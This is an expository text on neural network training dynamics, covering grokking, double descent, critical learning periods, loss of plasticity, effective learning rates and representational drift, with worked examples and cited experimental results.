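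The sudden rise in accuracy can come from a gradual change inside the network. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, point out that a prediction becomes correct only when the right answer's score overtakes that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. Suppose the right answer's score climbs at a constant rate from 0 to 10 over 10,000 steps, while the highest-scoring wrong answer stays between 4.5 and 5.5, depending on the example. Accuracy then rises from 0 to 100% between steps 4,500 and 5,500.

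Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies by studying the finished network, so their measures could not have predicted grokking in advance. More general measures don't need the answer first. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, stack a layer's activations on the training examples into a matrix F, with one row per example, and track how much

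C = FFᵀ / |F|²

changes over a given number of steps. Rotating the whole layer leaves C the same, so C registers changes in which examples the layer treats as similar, but not mere rotation. They applied this to transformers trained for a million steps on addition modulo 117, most of which fitted their training data within about 1,000 steps. The learning rates that led to grokking were also the ones at which the features changed faster.

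### A late passage from lazy to rich training

One explanation is that the network fits the training data lazily, with the features it had at the start, and learns better features only later. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, illustrate this with a target that depends on the square of one hidden direction β among D inputs:

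y = ½(β · x)²

Each neuron in their network responds to its weighted input h with h + (ε/2)h², where ε is small. The initial tangent kernel therefore suits linear functions much better than quadratic ones. Its eigenvalues are 1/D for linear functions and 2ε/D² for quadratic ones, so a lazy network needs about D²/(2ε) examples to learn the target, or 10,000 when D = 100 and ε = 0.5. A network that learns to align its neurons with β needs a number of examples closer to D.

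With an intermediate amount of data, the network first fits the training examples with linear functions, which are useless for this target, and the test loss rises. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the neurons begin to align with β and the test loss falls. Kumar and colleagues conclude that grokking needs initial features that suit the task badly, a start in the lazy regime, and enough data to generalise but not so much that the training and test losses fall together.

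One experiment tested the role of the initial features by using eigenvectors of the initial kernel as labels. When the labels came from the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the network generalised at once. With labels from the 70th eigenvector it grokked, and with labels from the 100th it never generalised.

### A slow pull from weight decay

The other leading explanation is that many solutions fit the training data, and weight decay slowly moves the network towards one with smaller weights. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, gives an example with just two weights. The model

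ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

learns addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that sum to 2 fit this example, but only w₁ = w₂ = 1 gives correct addition in general. Starting from (−1, 1), training reaches roughly (0, 2) within about ten steps. The training error is then almost zero, and weight decay does the rest.

For a small weight-decay coefficient λ, the difference between the weights shrinks as

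w₂ − w₁ = 2e^(−2λt)

and the mean squared error on random test sums falls as 2e^(−4λt). Halving λ doubles the time the model needs to reach any given test error.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove a general version for gradient flow with very small weight decay λ. Under certain smoothness conditions, the weights first move as if there were no weight decay, until they reach a set of solutions. After a time of order 1/λ, they begin to drift along this set in the direction that reduces their size fastest. The theorem concerns only the weights, so it doesn't guarantee better test performance. In Musat's experiments with modular addition, the network's updates came closest to this predicted direction just as it was grokking.

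According to Varma and colleagues (2023), the general solution has smaller weights because memorising needs larger weights with every extra training example, whereas a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. With enough data, the rule therefore needs smaller weights than memorising does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that this account led to correct predictions of two new effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has grokked loses its test accuracy when it continues training on too few examples. In "semi-grokking", the late rise in test accuracy stops partway.

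### What separates the two explanations

The two explanations differ in other predictions, but both predict that larger initial weights lengthen the delay, because such weights make training lazier and leave more for weight decay to remove.

| Condition | Late passage from lazy to rich | Slow pull from weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Larger output multiplier, same initial weights | Longer delay | No clear prediction |
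| Weaker weight decay | Longer delay only if decay is what ends lazy training | Delay grows as 1/λ |
| No weight decay | Grokking still possible | No late drift |
| Size of the weights during grokking | Can rise or fall | Falls |

Weight decay is not always necessary for grokking. Kumar and colleagues found grokking without it, while the weights were growing, both in their polynomial task and in a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 23. Lowering the output multiplier also made grokking disappear in a network trained on handwritten digits and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. The initial size of the weights therefore matters at least partly because it affects laziness.

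However, Nanda and colleagues' own transformers did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. They trained on 30% of the pairs, while Kumar and colleagues' modular addition network trained on 90%, which is an easier task. Boursier and colleagues also write that, to their knowledge, regression tasks can't show grokking without weight decay, although the polynomial task is a regression task. These results probably conflict because some networks fit their training data more closely than others. At exactly zero training error the gradient vanishes, and only weight decay or noise can still move the weights. The polynomial network still had some training error, so the gradient could keep changing its weights.

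The two explanations can also describe the same event. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, analysed networks whose initial weights are multiplied by a large factor α. Training is lazy at first because the weights are large. Weight decay shrinks them roughly as αe^(−λt), so they reach ordinary size, and laziness ends, at

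t ≈ ln(α)/λ

They proved that the transition is sharp when the initial weight scale α is large and the weight decay λ is small. Increasing α from 100 to 10,000 doubles the delay, and so does halving λ. In their experiments on addition modulo 97, larger initial weights and weaker weight decay both delayed grokking. Without weight decay, the network still generalised eventually, but gradually.

Late feature learning can make a network worse. Lyu and colleagues also constructed data for which the initial features were better than the later ones. The network reached perfect test accuracy, but long afterwards its accuracy suddenly dropped, which they call "misgrokking".

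### What sets the length of the delay

If weight decay sets the pace, the natural unit of time is 1/(ηλ) steps, the memory time of the weights at learning rate η. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested this on addition modulo 97 with η = 0.001 and ten runs per setting. The study reports these results:

| Weight decay λ | Runs that grokked | Average step of grokking | In units of 1/(ηλ) |
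|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 87 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 made grokking happen about six times sooner, which roughly fits the 1/λ rule. At 0.01, the rule predicts grokking after more than 100,000 steps, and the runs may have been too short to show it. At 2 and above, weight decay was strong enough to interfere with learning.

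The number of these units before grokking varies. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, one unit is 1,000 steps, and their network took about ten units to grok. The optimizer also affects the timing. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) finds that under AdamW the weights of small transformers shrink at about a quarter of the rate expected for plain gradient descent.

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) directly controlled the size of the weights. In ordinary runs, their networks grokked when the weights had shrunk to a nearly constant size. The networks also grokked when the researchers held the weights at other sizes throughout training, so that size is not a required threshold. Holding the weights at a 10% larger size roughly doubled the time to grok. This also made the updates smaller relative to the weights, but only by about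 10%, which is too little to explain the doubling on its own. Rescaling the weights once had little effect, because they soon returned to their usual size. The relationship changed in networks with layer normalisation, which makes the output less dependent on the size of the weights.

But a delay of order 1/(ηλ) doesn't prove that features are changing. Musat's two-weight model has such a delay, and its tangent kernel, x · x′, never changes. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives the same timing exactly for linear models and also finds it in modular addition. To show that late feature learning is responsible for the delay, researchers have to measure the features or intervene on them.

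### How a small remaining error can keep features moving

*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) reports that the tangent kernel of a two-layer network changes drastically after the network has overfitted its training data. Pracher and colleagues explain what could drive such a change. Weight decay pulls the outputs slightly below their targets, so some error remains even when every training answer is correct. In a two-layer network, the share of the target still missing along a kernel direction of strength Λ is

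2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

with λ suitably normalised. If Λ is 98 times λ, 2% is missing. If Λ is only twice λ, half is missing. The error is therefore largest, in relative terms, for patterns that the current features represent poorly. This error in turn strengthens the kernel in those directions:

dΛ/dt = 2λ(ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ)

Here y is the size of the target along that direction, and a, which they assume to be positive and roughly constant, measures how strongly the error changes the kernel. Because the whole right-hand side is multiplied by λ, growth takes a time of order 1/λ, or 1/(ηλ) steps. Growth stops when Λ(Λ + 2λ) = ay. In this theory, the features stop changing, but long after training accuracy has levelled off.

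In a network learning addition modulo 97, wave patterns in the kernel kept strengthening between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was at its maximum for much of that time. Pracher and colleagues also trained 7,560 small networks and 1,890 transformers with different learning rates (η) and weight decays (λ). In both groups, the time of grokking was proportional to 1/(ηλ).

A further experiment changed the kernel directly. The researchers trained 40 pairs of networks, with the same initial weights and data within each pair. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel towards that of an already trained network. Both then trained in the same way. On average, the penalized networks reached 50% test accuracy at about step 13,500, and the others at step 20,200. This is the best evidence that the state of the features affects the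 delay, though the penalty may also have changed other things in the networks.

### When test error falls, rises and falls again

In epoch-wise double descent, the test error falls, rises as the network overfits, and then falls a second time. Someone who stopped training when the error began to rise would miss the second fall.

Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, explain this with a linear model that has two groups of input features, one of strength σ₁ and the other of a lower strength σ₂. The correct answer depends on both. The test error is

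½(1 + Q − 2R)

where R measures how well the learned weights align with the correct ones, and Q is their squared size, adjusted for the strength of the features.

Suppose the groups are equally large. At the start, R and Q are both 0 and the error is 0.5. Once the model has learned the strong features, R and Q are both ½ and the error is 0.25. The part of the answer that depends on the weak features now looks like noise, and the model starts to fit it with the strong features. If this raises Q to 1 while R stays at ½, the error rises back to 0.5. When the model learns the weak features, R also reaches 1 and the error falls to 0.

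The shape of the curve depends on the ratio κ = σ₁/σ₂. With κ = 100, the error falls twice. With κ = 100,000, the model learns the weak features so slowly that the error doesn't fall a second time within any practical run, and the result looks like ordinary overfitting. The paper describes κ = 100 as a hundredfold difference in speed, but in its formulas learning speed is proportional to σ², so the difference is 10,000-fold.

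Weight decay can remove the second fall too. In the model it has about the same effect as stopping training after 1/(ηλ) steps. With a moderate amount, the model still overfits using the strong features but doesn't learn the weak ones, while a large amount also prevents the overfitting. When Pezeshki and colleagues varied the weight decay in an 18-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels, they found the same three patterns. The match is only qualitative, because they did not identify fast and slow features inside the network.

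Other work supports the general idea of different timescales more firmly than it supports this particular model. Pezeshki and colleagues cite two independent analyses, by Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) and by Stephenson and Lee (2021), which reached similar conclusions from different assumptions about the data. Heckel and Yilmaz also eliminated the double descent by adjusting the learning rates of different weights, which is more direct evidence that the timescales matter. Davies and colleagues (2023) later argued that grokking and double descent both arise because networks learn different patterns at different speeds, but Truong and colleagues consider them mathematically different kinds of transition.

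In Pezeshki and colleagues' model, the features are fixed properties of the input, and only the weights on them change. A second fall in test error is therefore a sign of unfinished learning, but not necessarily of new features.

### Late changes outside small tasks

Boursier and colleagues cite work that induced grokking in image classification and in judging whether film reviews are positive, by combining small datasets, large initial weights and weight decay. Truong and colleagues cite another study that found grokking on similar tasks without weight decay. Grokking is not limited to arithmetic, but most known cases depend on settings that researchers chose to produce it. Nanda and colleagues found that even in modular addition, the gap between training and test performance closes with enough data.

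Grokking is unlikely to appear in the overall loss during language-model pre-training. The models train on much of their text only once, so their training loss stays close to their loss on new text, and neither gets near zero. Grokking could still occur for text that is repeated many times, or for a narrow skill with few examples, but it would hardly change the overall loss.

In language models, features can keep changing long after performance has levelled off, without causing a later jump in performance. This happened with the features behind verb agreement in Pythia-1B and the grammar neurons in Wilam's code model.

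## What happens to features when the data keep changing?

A network whose features barely change may have little left to learn from its data, or it may have become unable to change. These cases look alike while the data stay the same. Researchers can tell them apart by changing the data and checking whether the network forms new features.

### Early limits on later learning

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained an image network on blurred photographs, then on sharp ones for 160 epochs. If the blurred phase lasted longer than 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times as high as without the blur. Forty epochs of blur did the most damage when they began around epoch 30, and little or none when they began much later. Achille and colleagues called this a critical learning period, after similar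 periods in the development of animal vision. Turning the early images upside down did no lasting harm, so the damage seems to come from missing fine detail rather than from the change in data itself. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found such periods in networks simple enough to analyse exactly, where they depend on depth and on the structure of the data.

Part of the damage comes from the learning-rate schedule. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) repeated the blur experiment with a learning rate that fell by 3% per epoch, so after 60 epochs of blur, training on sharp images began at only 16% of the initial rate. Resetting the rate to its initial value almost closed the gap in accuracy. It also removed the penalty for warm-starting (training first on a small part of the data and then on all of it). But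 Achille and colleagues had found critical periods at a constant learning rate too, so the schedule can't be the only cause.

A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn over many tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on thousands of tasks in turn, each of which was to distinguish two kinds of object. The tasks stayed equally difficult on average, but the networks' accuracy fell from up to 88% on early tasks to about that of a linear network or worse by the 2,000th. A penalty on large weights prevented the decline over at least 5,000 tasks. Continually resetting a small fraction of little-used neurons to random weights worked best.

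Many neurons in such networks stop responding to any input, but these dead neurons don't fully explain the decline. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) describes a network whose accuracy fell from 81.8% to 54.9% over 500 tasks, with 90% of the neurons in its last hidden layer dead by the end. At a tenth of the learning rate, the network kept its ability to learn although 49% of those neurons were dead. In another experiment, capping the size of the weights preserved the ability to learn even though 91% of the neurons in the first hidden layer were dead.

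*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that no other single indicator, including the size of the weights, is reliable either. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) attributes the loss of plasticity to several independent mechanisms, so fixing one can leave the others in place. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that networks lose less plasticity when the data change gradually.

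### The effective learning rate

Growing weights can slow a network's learning even if the learning rate stays constant. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. Doubling the weights that feed into such a layer leaves its output the same, so only the direction of these weights affects the output. As the weights grow, a training step of the same length changes their direction less.

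If doubling the weights doesn't change the output, it halves the gradient. A step of gradient descent is then half as long, on weights that are twice as long, so it turns them about a quarter as far. Adam roughly cancels the size of the gradient, so its step keeps its length and turns the weights half as far. The effective learning rate takes this into account. For weights of length |θ|, it is

η/|θ|² for gradient descent

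η/|θ| for Adam

If the weights triple in length, Adam's effective rate falls by two-thirds and that of gradient descent by eight-ninths. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, warn that this hidden decay can bring learning almost to a halt before the task is finished. Their remedy adds normalisation layers and keeps rescaling each layer's weights W to their initial length:

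W ← W × |W₀|/|W|

The effective rate then follows whatever schedule the researcher sets.

In their work on grokking, Lyle and colleagues raised the effective learning rate again after it had fallen, which they call re-warming. They expected this to help networks replace old features. A simplified calculation shows how larger weights reduce the effect of each update. If the updates are random with typical size σ, the learning rate is η, and the weights have grown to α times their initial length, one step turns a layer's activations on an input by an angle whose tangent is about ησ/α. With ησ = 0.1, the angle is 5.7 degrees at the initial length and 1.1 degrees once the weights are five times as long.

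To check whether features really changed, they used two measures. The first is the change in the matrix C from their grokking experiments, which records which examples a layer treats as similar. The second compares activation patterns, which record only whether each neuron is active:

A(i, j) = 1 if neuron j is active on example i, and 0 otherwise

If a neuron's response to one photograph rises from 1 to 5, C changes but A doesn't. If a weak response disappears, an entry of A flips while C hardly changes. A large change in both measures is therefore better evidence of feature learning than a change in either alone.

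### What re-warming did

The first test examined grokking in small transformers that learned addition modulo 117 from a fifth of the possible sums. When Lyle and colleagues periodically rescaled the weights to their original length, the transformers generalised quickly with every random seed. Without rescaling, they did so only with strong weight decay. Weight decay may therefore speed up grokking partly by keeping the effective learning rate high. It probably has other effects too, because the effective rate alone doesn't explain the delays that Truong and colleagues measured.

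In another experiment, transformers trained for up to several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for grokking. When the researchers raised the rate to 0.01, the features changed and the networks generalised. Raising it to only 0.001 had neither effect. So a network can look settled for most of a long run and still be able to form new features.

However, changing features doesn't always improve them. When the transformers included normalisation layers, rescaling the weights stopped them from generalising at all. The layers had made the inputs to the attention heads so large that each head focused on very few positions, which made the heads hard to train. The transformers generalised once the researchers also applied weight decay to the normalisation layers' scale parameters.

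The second test was warm-starting, where the network has to replace features it has already learned, not just random ones. Image networks trained for 70 epochs on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10, then for another 70 on the full set, with the learning rate raised again at the start of the second stage. During that stage, features changed noticeably less in networks whose weights were free to grow than in those with constrained weights, although the updates were about the same size. This is good evidence that the ratio of update size to weight size matters, not the update size alone. With constrained weights, the final accuracy also no longer depended on how much data the network had seen first.

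Pawlak had closed the same gap by resetting the learning rate without constraining the weights. Those networks used weight decay, which also limits their growth, so the two results may not conflict. Re-warming did not need precise timing, since a five-cycle schedule also worked when the new data arrived mid-cycle. With some other settings, the rate had to rise above its original value to close the gap.

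Results were more mixed in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to play Atari games from its own experience, so its data change as its play improves. Across 57 games, repeated re-warming beat a constant learning rate but did only about as well as a single gradual decay. Time spent at suitable learning rates may therefore have mattered more than raising the rate late in training. In 20 games with four times as many updates per step of play, cycling the rate often helped but made learning unstable in some. Re-warming for ten cycles and then keeping the rate low gave more consistent gains.

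### When more feature learning hurts

A network that readily changes its features can overwrite those it needs for earlier tasks. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, varied the amount of feature learning directly, by dividing the output of a network of width N by

γ = γ₀√N

and adjusting the learning rate to match. A γ₀ near 0 makes training lazy, and γ₀ = 1 makes it rich. They measured forgetting as the share of a task's best accuracy that the network loses by the end of training. A fall from 100% to 80% counts as 20%, and one from 40% to 30% as 25%.

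When networks trained on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 at once, more feature learning always lowered the error. When the same classes came as five successive tasks of two classes each, the best value of γ₀ was about 0.1. Below that, the networks forgot little but learned each new task less well. Above it, forgetting rose sharply and the networks learned new tasks only slightly better. The best value was the same for narrow and wide networks. The learning rate may explain part of the sharp rise in forgetting, because it grew with γ₀², and Graldi and colleagues suspect it was too high in the rich regime.

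The tangent kernel describes how forgetting happens. If e(x) is the correct answer minus the network's output, the loss on the old task changes during training on the new one as

dL_old/dt = −Σ e(x) K(x, x′) e(x′)

where x runs over the old examples and x′ over the new ones. If the kernel between the two tasks is zero, learning the new task leaves the old outputs unchanged. In rich training, the kernel itself changes as the network learns the new task. The equation holds for any γ₀, so it doesn't explain by itself why rich networks forget more, but in the experiments greater feature change went with more forgetting.

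Graldi and colleagues used Permuted MNIST to vary how much the data change. Each of five tasks shows the same handwritten digits with some pixels rearranged in a random order fixed for that task. Task similarity is the fraction of pixels that stay in place. At a similarity of 1, all the tasks are identical. At 0.5, a central square containing half the pixels is scrambled, and at 0, the whole image is scrambled. They trained a network of width 4,096 for five epochs on each task.

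When the tasks were more similar, the features changed less at a given γ₀, and the network could use more feature learning before forgetting increased. The best γ₀ therefore moved towards 1. In a smaller experiment with two tasks of 30 images each, the best γ₀ for completely scrambled images was again about 0.1, and a calculation for infinitely wide networks gave the same optimum.

Features from one task can also make further change unnecessary. With photographs from TinyImageNet divided into five tasks of 40 classes, the best γ₀ was about 1. Beyond a certain γ₀, more feature learning on the first task did not lead to more change on later ones, and forgetting decreased. Graldi and colleagues suggest that the first task supplied features that later ones could reuse, much as pre-training does. With only two classes per task, the features kept changing.

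### Drift is not forgetting

A network can keep an old skill while its features change. Suppose a picture of a cat produces the activations (1, 0) and the last layer has weights (1, 0), so the output is 1. If later training moves both the activations and the weights to (0, 1), the representation has drifted but the output is still 1. If the activations move and the last layer keeps its old weights, the output falls to 0, and the network has forgotten the skill.

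van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, draw the line in the same way, and they add that in drift the changes must accumulate, which excludes fluctuations around a fixed state. Loss of plasticity is different again, because it concerns how well the network learns new tasks.

Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, measured drift in image networks that learned 20 tasks of five ImageNet classes each. After every task, they ran the same set of first-task images through the network. Without protection against forgetting, the networks soon forgot earlier tasks. With replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training data, the networks retained those tasks well, but their activations on the first-task images grew steadily less similar to the original activations.

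Much of this change preserved the relations between images. Si and Qin scored how closely the pattern of similarities among the old images matched between checkpoints, where 1 means an identical pattern. In the last three of the network's four stages, the score was still 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks, while the activations on individual images had changed much more. A rotation of the activations would leave the score at exactly 1, so rotation can account for only part of the drift.

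The same happened in a recurrent network that learned 18 tasks modelled on psychology experiments. With replay, its accuracy stayed at 95% or higher on nearly all tasks, but its full activity on the first task had a correlation of only 0.59 between the checkpoints furthest apart. Each neuron's average activity was more stable (a correlation of about 0.63) than the exact timing of its activity (about 0.43).

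Other methods prevent forgetting by restricting the weights. Elastic weight consolidation adds the penalty

(λ/2) Σ Fₖ(θₖ − θₖ*)²

for every earlier task, where θₖ* is the value of weight k after that task and Fₖ estimates how important the weight is to it. With a large λ, the penalty almost froze the image network's representations, but the network then learned later tasks poorly. This was a deliberately extreme setting, so it doesn't show how a milder penalty would compare with replay.

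Si and Qin isolated the effect of limiting drift more cleanly in a further experiment, where they kept replay and added a penalty for changing the representation of the first task. Stronger penalties reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task unchanged, but they lowered accuracy on new tasks. Drift may help a network to learn, or it may just be a side effect of weight changes that learning requires. The experiment doesn't show which, and a different way of suppressing drift might reduce accuracy on new tasks less.

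### Why did the features slow down?

These experiments suggest a way to find out why a network's features have started changing more slowly. Researchers can train copies of the network on data that require new features, some copies at the current effective learning rate and some at a higher one, and compare them with a new network.

| Cause of the slowdown | New data, current effective rate | New data, higher effective rate |
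|---|---|---|
| Little left to learn | Features change readily | Features change readily |
| Larger weights or a lower learning rate | Features change little | Features change readily |
| Lost capacity to change | Network learns poorly | Network still learns worse than a new one |

The causes can occur together. The TinyImageNet networks probably had little left to learn, since they did well on later tasks without changing much further and their learning rate restarted with each task. But tasks with 40 classes involve 20 times as many training steps as tasks with two, so larger weights may have contributed. In the warm-started networks of Lyle and colleagues, a low effective learning rate explains most of the problem, because raising it restored both feature change and accuracy.

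There is some evidence that language models lose capacity to learn as their data change. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens at a time. After each round of all eight, they trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, although the effect was small and larger models improved at first. The learning rate returned to the same level for every language, so a falling rate can't be the cause. Larger weights can't fully explain it either, because in the 106-million-parameter model the average weight shrank for 12 rounds while learning got worse. The study measured how efficiently the models learned, which is only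 indirect evidence about their features.

The decline also occurred in the three models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages. A network can therefore become less able to learn even when its data never change. For the models that switched languages, the decline began after about

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by about 77%. For a billion parameters, the fitted formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens, about six times as many as Pythia-1B saw in training. If the formula holds at that size, lost capacity is unlikely to be why Pythia's features changed slowly late in training. It is harder to rule out for Wilam's code model, whose 2 trillion training tokens come close to the 2.5 trillion or so that the formula gives for a model of its size.
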